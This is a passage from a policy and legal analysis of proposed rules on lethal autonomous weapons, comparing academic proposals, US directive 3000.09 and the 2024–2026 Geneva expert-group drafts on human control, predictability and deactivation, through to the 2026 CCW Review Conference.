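
Levels 3 and 4 require an agreed exception for the particular weapon and use. These exceptions are if-then rules about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming count in favour of level 1 or 2.

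Weapons A and B both look like level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not consider a boundary in space and time enough by itself, but they allow for limits so strict that the choice of targets can be reliably traced to a person. Their example is a salvo of missiles fired at a specific line of tanks that people have already identified. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but the salvo counts as level 1 because the decision belongs to whoever ordered the attack.

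They treat the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches a "kill box" for targets. Its operator has good reason to believe that the box contains targets, but the missile selects what to hit. They call this a borderline case and would not make it an exception. They also report that the Royal Air Force could not use an early version in Afghanistan because it worked only autonomously, which the rules of engagement did not permit. The air force had the missile modified so that a person could select the target by laser.

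Weapon A is like the salvo if only the observed tanks can be in the box during those five minutes. If another vehicle could drive in, Weapon A is like Brimstone, and its learned recognition also counts against it. A commander would have to know what was inside the box to get permission, since drawing a smaller one would not be enough.

Weapon B has no such route. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur when she gives an order and would not occur otherwise. Weapon B fails this test, however well the commander understands its sensors, because a lorry that leaves a farm ten minutes early can change what the weapon destroys.

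Exceptions can grow, as they did in directive 3000.09. The 2012 version, as Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, allowed supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations and platforms with people in them. In 2023, the Department of Defense extended the corresponding exemption from senior review to weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. Each step has a sensible military reason, but protecting people from a missile is a stronger reason to accept errors than protecting a drone.

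Exceptions for urgency can also become broad, because many military needs are urgent in a long war. For example, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive one or both senior reviews when the military need is urgent, according to SOFREP's *DoD on Killer AI Robots*.

The proposal guards against this by requiring states to agree on every exception. In *Filling the Empty Box*, an earlier version, Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted level 4 for weapons with exclusively defensive functions. The 2021 version adds that these weapons may attack only objects, which matters because an army can call a gun that shoots people near its base defensive. Requiring consensus would keep the list of exceptions short, but it would also let one state block a reasonable exception and give countries with many autonomous weapons a strong reason not to join. The level 4 exception also depends on supervisors being able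 to use their veto in practice, and if Bode and Watts are right about air defence, it would approve some systems whose supervisors cannot do so.

### Who has to prove compliance, and when

The default affects who has to persuade whom. Under the ICRC's proposal, an army's own reviewers would normally judge whether a weapon falls under the ban, and a critic would have to show they were wrong. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, a state that wants an exception has to notify the other states, write the rule and justify it. The difference matters most for a new weapon like A, about which outsiders know almost nothing.

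The first step in proving that a new weapon meets the requirements is a legal review by the state that develops or buys it. Switzerland suggested relying on strict national reviews instead of a new treaty, and many military powers liked the idea. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the criteria may differ between countries and change over time, so a weapon that fails an American review today could pass later if the policy changes.

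Outsiders cannot check the results either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon declined to discuss the directive's review process for any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) said the department was still sharing little information. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a list of a weapon's weaknesses, but a state could still publish which weapons it has reviewed and for what kinds of surroundings.

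Reviews may also become faster. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and to reuse approvals and test results from elsewhere in the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he issued a corrected copy in November. Ten days may be enough to review a net that catches drones, but lawyers reviewing a weapon like A in that time would depend almost entirely on what the testers had already found.

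Testers must therefore supply most of the proof for weapon A. The directive requires realistic tests, and further tests if changes to the design or surroundings make them necessary. The Senate committee's draft would write testing criteria into law and give the Pentagon's independent testing office a central role. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. A strict testing requirement would have little effect without the staff to run the tests.

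No test can establish who will be in the area on the day of an attack. The commander has to judge that when she activates the weapon, so a standard could require her to record its boundary, its time limit, what she expected it to find and when someone last checked the ground. For weapon A, she might attach a photograph taken a minute before launch. For weapon B, she would have to explain in writing why she believed the roads would stay clear for six hours, and she might not have a good reason.

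If investigators had weapon B's sensor readings after a wrongful strike, they could reconstruct its decision from its simple thresholds. Weapon A's image would show what was in view but perhaps not why the weapon attacked. As described, neither weapon sends anything back and each destroys itself, so investigators would have neither the readings nor the image. The Senate draft's rule on records would close this gap, and the draft's proposed repository of failures and near misses could help testers find recurring faults.

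Records do not guarantee that anyone answers for the harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that criminal responsibility usually requires intent or knowledge. A commander could say she did not foresee the error, and engineers could say they could not test for every battlefield. Some people propose that the state should pay for the damage regardless of who was at fault, but Amoroso and Tamburrini do not consider compensation a substitute for criminal responsibility.

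A rule could make it harder for commanders to plead ignorance by requiring them to sign a statement before launch. The statement would name the objects that might trigger the weapon and give the evidence that none were nearby, and a prosecutor could compare it with what the commander knew. A state that failed to keep these records could also lose the benefit of the doubt in an investigation, although prosecutors would still have to prove an individual's guilt in a criminal court.

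## What states agreed and disputed in Geneva, 2024 to 2026

Governments faced many of these drafting choices in the Group of Governmental Experts, the body that negotiates on autonomous weapons under the CCW. From 2024 to 2026 it had to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it.

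The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was provisional because delegations treated nothing as agreed until they had agreed on everything. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that In den Bosch presented his changes to observers at an online meeting in January.

The main record of the later debate is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. They contain errors, so they are better evidence of a delegation's argument than of its exact words. Paragraph numbers also changed between drafts, so identifying a paragraph requires both its number and the draft's date.

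### A ban on effects that nobody can foresee

The December text prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances (paragraph III.2). The ban applies to particular uses of a weapon, not to its design. An army could therefore use weapon A, the tank-hunting weapon with the unexplained neural network, in its small area of desert, but not in a town where nobody could say what it might hit.

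The word "and" allows two readings. The more natural one forbids a use if people cannot anticipate the effects or cannot limit them, while a narrower one forbids it only if they can do neither. Weapon B searches 200 square kilometres of farmland for six hours. Its effects are limited in the sense that it stays in its area and destroys itself on time, but the commander cannot anticipate which farm lorries it will meet. The first reading forbids this use, and the second might allow it. The reference to humanitarian law favours the first, because that law requires people both to forecast civilian harm and to limit it.

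On 2 September 2026, Israel asked the group to delete "anticipated" from the clause, by then paragraph 32. It argued that the law requires commanders to make reasonable efforts to assess the harm they expect, using the information they have, but does not make foreseeable effects a separate condition for using a weapon. It added that unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States said it could work with both concepts but opposed a new prohibition where existing ones already applied. Austria replied that the clause reflected existing law and had long been in the text.

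Israel is right that the relevant part of Article 51 mentions only limiting effects. But the clause requires no more foresight than the law already does. Israel itself says a commander must assess expected harm before attacking, and she cannot do that if she cannot anticipate the weapon's effects. Deleting the word might leave her legal duties unchanged, but it would make the use of weapon B easier to justify, because its user could cite the boundary and the timer.

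Under the December text, states were also not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. By September this was paragraph 34, and Russia, Türkiye and Israel wanted to remove it. South Korea supported its purpose but wanted an exception for research and training. On 3 September, In den Bosch deleted the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Without the paragraph, the ban on unforeseeable effects would apply only once somebody used the weapon.

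### Limits on scale, parameters and targets

The December text lists measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. One measure (III.7.B) is to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. This treats the limits as a way to anticipate effects, much as Musco Eklund suggested when she called predictability a possible "goal-element".

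The measure contains no figures, but an army would still have to show that the limits it chose let the commander adequately anticipate the effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC acknowledged on 1 September that the measures set no maximum area or time. It argued against weakening them further because they were already so general.

In August 2026 the Chair proposed leaving out the number of engagements. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but joined the ICRC, Nigeria and others in asking for it to be restored. Norway wanted to limit how many engagements a weapon could carry out before somebody had to authorise more. If a weapon with ten warheads needed new authorisation after every two strikes, people would have to make five decisions to use all ten, instead of one. This would partly meet Article 36's demand for a new human judgement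 between attacks, which a general reference to scale would not.

Under another measure (III.7.C), states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The word "significantly" leaves room for small changes, which can add up. If a weapon widened the range of heat it accepts by 5 per cent at a time, 20 changes would make the range about 2.65 times as wide (1.05²⁰), even though each change might look insignificant.

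The September version of this measure allowed modifications that a human executed or authorised. Israel proposed forbidding only modifications that would violate humanitarian law, because a lawful update might happen within preset constraints with no one involved at the time. Israel's version would be harder to apply. An inspector can check whether someone authorised a change, but would have to predict how the altered weapon will behave to know whether the change will lead to unlawful attacks.

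The last measure in the December list (III.7.E) confines weapons to "a defined perimeter" and their targets to "military objects". A defined perimeter can still be very large. The target restriction is also looser than in an earlier draft, which allowed only objectives that are military by nature.

On 1 September, the ICRC asked for the words "by nature" to be restored, because other objects, such as the bus in its working paper, can lose their military status before the weapon strikes. Without those words, the time limit matters more, since the commander has to know how long the soldiers will stay on the bus.

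"Military objects" is an odd phrase, since the treaty term is "military objectives". States probably did not mean it to rule out attacks on soldiers, although it would if read literally, because soldiers are not objects. States are unlikely to adopt so important a ban in passing, and in September Stop Killer Robots was still calling for a ban on weapons that target people.

### A timer or an operator

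III.7.D of the December text is the clearest case of one requirement replacing another. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. Because of the "or", a built-in timer is enough. The BONUS shell and weapons A and B all meet this measure, although nobody can recall them.

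The ICRC's proposal allows self-destruction where monitoring and intervention are not feasible. The December clause has no such condition, so an army could leave out the radio link just to save money.

Unlike a timer, an operator can respond when civilians arrive unexpectedly. The model of expected wrongful attacks, E = r × A × T × p, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a weapon searches one square kilometre for six hours and mistakes one lookalike in 20 for a target. After an hour, refugees begin to arrive, and r, the rate at which civilian lookalikes appear, rises to 1 per square kilometre per hour. If only the timer can stop the weapon, E for the remaining five hours is 1 × 1 × 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, or an average of one wrongful attack in four such operations. An operator who notices the refugees and recalls the weapon within six minutes of their arrival reduces E to 0.005, or one in 200.

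An operator would make almost no difference to a shell that searches for four seconds. The timer is also the better safeguard when an enemy jams the link. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would give civilians both kinds of protection, but BONUS would then fail the requirement because it lacks an operator link, which it hardly needs. Drafters could make the requirement depend on duration, so that a munition that searches for seconds needs only a timer and one that searches for hours needs both. They would then have to decide how to treat long-range weapons whose links an enemy is likely to jam.

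### Whether the measures are compulsory

Delegations disagreed on 1 September about whether states must adopt all of these clauses or can choose among them, which affects how much each clause matters. The December text introduces the list with "should" and "inter alia", so other measures might also serve.

The ICRC considered every measure necessary, though the details could vary from case to case. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances and wanted to add "where appropriate". Pakistan preferred compulsory wording, but would accept an opening sentence that left open whether the measures were compulsory, as long as it did not make them optional.

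In den Bosch had drafted such a sentence, and Norway praised it for presenting the measures as neither mandatory nor optional. The wording was a reasonable way to reach consensus, but it left the main question about replacement to later negotiators. The user of weapon B could still argue that its chain of command, perimeter and timer were enough.

Stop Killer Robots worried that states could treat the measures in the revised draft of 3 September as an "optional menu", according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible" in the new paragraph 36, which covers the factors people should consider when exercising judgement. It feared that an army in intense fighting could call human judgement unfeasible and let the software run unmonitored.

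### Four disputed terms

The December text omits the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". It partly overlaps with them in meaning, since it calls on states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and to provide "understandable" interfaces. The four terms had returned by the draft final report, which the UN's disarmament office dates to 7 July (UNODA, 2026). Stop Killer Robots welcomed their return when the group met on 2 September.

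In his August suggestions, the Chair removed the qualifier "adequate" and extended the wording to the weapon's effects. In the revised paragraph 40C, he asked states to ensure that a weapon operates in a predictable and reliable manner, and that its functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable.

Pakistan made the fullest case for all four terms. The draft asked people to judge, from the anticipated effects, whether an attack would be lawful. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if they can predict the weapon's behaviour, and that the judgement means little unless the weapon then behaves consistently. It also argued that investigators need traceability and explainability to establish accountability after an attack. When Türkiye called individual criminal responsibility for autonomous attacks an unsettled area of law, in den Bosch made a similar argument, replying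 that this difficulty was exactly why the text contained such terms.

The argument is strong for prior judgement but somewhat overstated for accountability. Prosecutors could establish that a commander knowingly sent a weapon tested in the desert into a crowded town, even if they never learned why its network targeted a particular bus. An explanation of the network's choice would be much more useful if the commander had followed the instructions and the question was whether the designers were at fault.

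Russia objected that nobody had made clear what the terms meant or how armies would apply them. It offered to help define them, either in the paragraph or separately, but would not accept mentioning them without definitions. The objection was fair, since even supporters of the terms used them in different ways, but it supports defining them more than deleting them. Nottingham University supplied four short definitions the next day. For example, it described traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Norway thought states could list elements for later negotiation without fully agreeing on what every term meant.

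According to the United Nations transcript, Britain said on the afternoon of 2 September that none of the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had a distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments used them widely. It warned that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Britain therefore suggested dropping that word and relying on "explainable". But traceability is useful in its own right, because good records can help investigators even when nobody can explain the software's reasoning.

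The United States objected to the whole paragraph. It opposed any "abstract requirement to understand" a weapon, arguing that humanitarian law contains no such norm. It was willing to work with some of the terms if the text explained how they related to distinction, proportionality and precautions. It proposed instead that states use testing to assess reliability, and its text left out the other three terms.

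The ICRC also derives the need to understand a weapon from the rules on attacks. But the United States would leave commanders to work out how much understanding those rules require, while the ICRC wants the instrument to give commanders more guidance.

| Delegation, 2 September 2026 | Predictable | Reliable | Explainable | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
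| France | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep, with "adequately" |
| United Kingdom | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Keep | Keep | Replace with "explainable" |
| India | Willing to work on it | Willing to work on it | Reservations | Reservations |
| Israel | Keep for the weapon's functions, with "sufficiently" | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Delete | Delete |
| China | Delete | No objection | Delete | Delete |
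| Russia | Define first | Not questioned | Define first | Define first |
| United States | Leave out | Assess through testing | Leave out | Leave out |

Reliability met the least resistance, but if states kept only this term, even a landmine could satisfy it.

### What "adequately" would add

Several delegations thought a qualifier could make the paragraph acceptable. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that a literal reader might think the text requires a guarantee. France said total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary. Norway did not think a good-faith reader would take the text to require certainty, but it could accept a qualifier if this reassured others.

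Australia's version was the most useful because it explained why a system needs to be predictable and explainable. Under it, a system should be adequately predictable and explainable to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law. By this test, weapon A could be adequately predictable for an empty square kilometre of desert but not for a town. Without that stated purpose, "adequately" would be about as open to interpretation as "appropriate" in the American directive.

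On 3 September the Chair's revised draft dropped "explainable" and put "adequately" before "reliable". "Predictable" now appeared elsewhere in the sentence without a qualifier, so Türkiye's objection remained. The United States said it would prefer to delete the paragraph, now numbered 39C, and Israel agreed. Pakistan, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland and others defended the remaining text. Pakistan said it was not seeking absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier. Peru said that if others reopened the paragraph to delete terms, it would ask to restore "explainable".

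Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, had already suggested how to keep the substance of the four terms if the terms themselves were not accepted. It pointed out that the ban on effects people cannot anticipate already covers predictability, that the clauses on testing and bias concern reliability, and that the duty to ensure understanding covers much of explainability. Only traceability was not adequately covered, so the two institutions proposed a sentence telling states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned.

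This would be easier to enforce than a general call for traceable weapons, because an inspector can ask to see the logs. Weapons A and B would fail because they leave no records. But the proposal depends on states keeping the other clauses. If they deleted the word "anticipated" from the ban, as Israel wanted, they would also remove much of the substance of the predictability requirement.

### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

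Under the December text, states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood", by testing the weapon and training the people who command and operate it (IV.4). In the draft of 3 September, states had to ensure only that these things "can be understood", a phrase the United States had used in its proposal the day before. In den Bosch explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure.

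The change moves the requirement from what people know to what they could know. Suppose the maker of weapon B supplies a clear manual listing every farm vehicle that might trigger it, but the commander never opens the manual and so does not understand the weapon. Under the December wording, a critic could say that the state had failed to ensure understanding, but under the September wording the state could argue that the manual made the weapon understandable.

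In den Bosch had a point, because a state cannot guarantee that a commander will remember her training under fire. The new wording also resembles the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which can be met by a person who is "in a position to understand" the system. But their condition requires a particular responsible person, and "can be understood" does not specify who must be able to understand the weapon. The new wording could be met even if the only person able to understand the weapon were a factory engineer who does not choose where to send it.

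Other duties limit the effect of the change. The September draft still contained measures on training. The ICRC also interprets existing law to mean that a commander who doesn't know what could trigger her weapon uses it indiscriminately, whatever the Geneva elements contain. The change would matter most in judging the state that gave her the weapon.

### What control does not mean

The December text uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In August the Chair changed this to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the older order could suggest continuous human control over a weapon's operation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself. Pakistan also thought judgement should come first, since people have to judge what the law requires before they can apply limits to the weapon.

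The delegations disagreed less about continuous control than this dispute suggests. Ireland, which supported strong wording, had proposed a text under which control need not be constant or direct, and Norway and Pakistan supported that proposal. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack.

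States disagreed about what people must still be able to do after launch. The Chair's August wording allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would be lawful. Norway feared that, under this wording, a judgement before activation would always be enough, even though the duty of constant care may require people to reassess. Pakistan warned that a state could make this judgement in good faith and meet the requirement "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to constrain the weapon afterwards.

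Ireland's text therefore also required people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this would be impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the capacity is needed only when the law calls for a new judgement. That answers most of Singapore's concern, because a gun firing at a missile for five seconds leaves no time for a new judgement. The requirement would still constrain the use of weapon B, whose commander might learn after two hours that lorries were on the road and be unable to act on it.

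On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye put on record its interpretation that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye made joining the consensus conditional on understandings of this kind. Ireland and Norway had been willing to write the second point into the text, but it does not settle whether people need some way to intervene in a search that lasts for hours. The first point matters more, because it gives Türkiye a basis for arguing that the clause on control adds nothing to existing law.

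### The report of 4 September

The group adopted its final report by consensus that night. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published in the Express Tribune, put the number of countries at 128 and said the text was not yet public. UNODA has since listed it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

In den Bosch summarised the report a week later for the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, according to another unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table compares his summary with the earlier drafts.

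| Subject | 18 December 2025 | Chair's August 2026 suggestions | Draft of 3 September 2026 | Chair's summary of the adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Included (III.2) | Included (32) | Included (32) | Mentions prohibitions without listing them |
| Human role | Human judgement and control (III.6) | Control and human judgement (36) | Control and human judgement (35) | Control and human judgement |
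| Understanding | "Are understood" (IV.4) | States ensure understanding (40) | "Can be understood" (39) | "Can be understood" |
| The four terms | None | All four (40C) | All except "explainable" (39C) | Not mentioned |
| Manufacture and transfer | Restricted (III.4) | Restricted (34) | Removed | Not mentioned |

The summary confirms that the weaker wording on understanding survived. It does not show whether "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" also survived, because a short speech could easily leave them out. It also does not show whether the report kept the ban on unforeseeable effects. Legal reviews were in paragraph 38 on 3 September but in paragraph 37 in Türkiye's statement the next day, so an earlier paragraph had probably been removed or merged with another, though the numbering does not show which. Austria told the same committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental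 changes at the last minute and that the report had lost important paragraphs.

The Chair also recorded the group's understanding that whether a system fits its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which has an exemption based on intended use. The Altius drones seem to fall within the Geneva description even if their operators normally make the final decision.

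He also clarified that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the weapon makes its own selection. This distinguishes an attack on tanks that an observer has just seen from weapon B's search for anything warm and tank-sized. If the drone swarm's target formation scatters before the drones arrive, and they then search for any tank they can find, they are choosing from a class of targets rather than attacking the group that people identified.

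### The Review Conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Campaigners wanted the conference to open treaty negotiations at once. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

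States agreed instead that a group of governmental experts will spend two years elaborating an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The same article, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most countries favoured a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

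Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee.

The disputed words will matter more if the document is legally binding. A state that dislikes the clause on deactivation can ignore it in a voluntary document, but in a binding protocol it would have a strong reason to insist on "and/or", because with that wording a timer would be enough to keep weapon B legal under the clause. Countries that want a treaty may therefore have to accept looser wording to bind the states most likely to use these weapons, or keep the strict wording in a document that binds no one.

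The CCW decides by consensus, so even the looser version would need every state's consent. Russia told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Türkiye had said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Either country could block a binding protocol, even one made up entirely of clauses it had accepted on 4 September.
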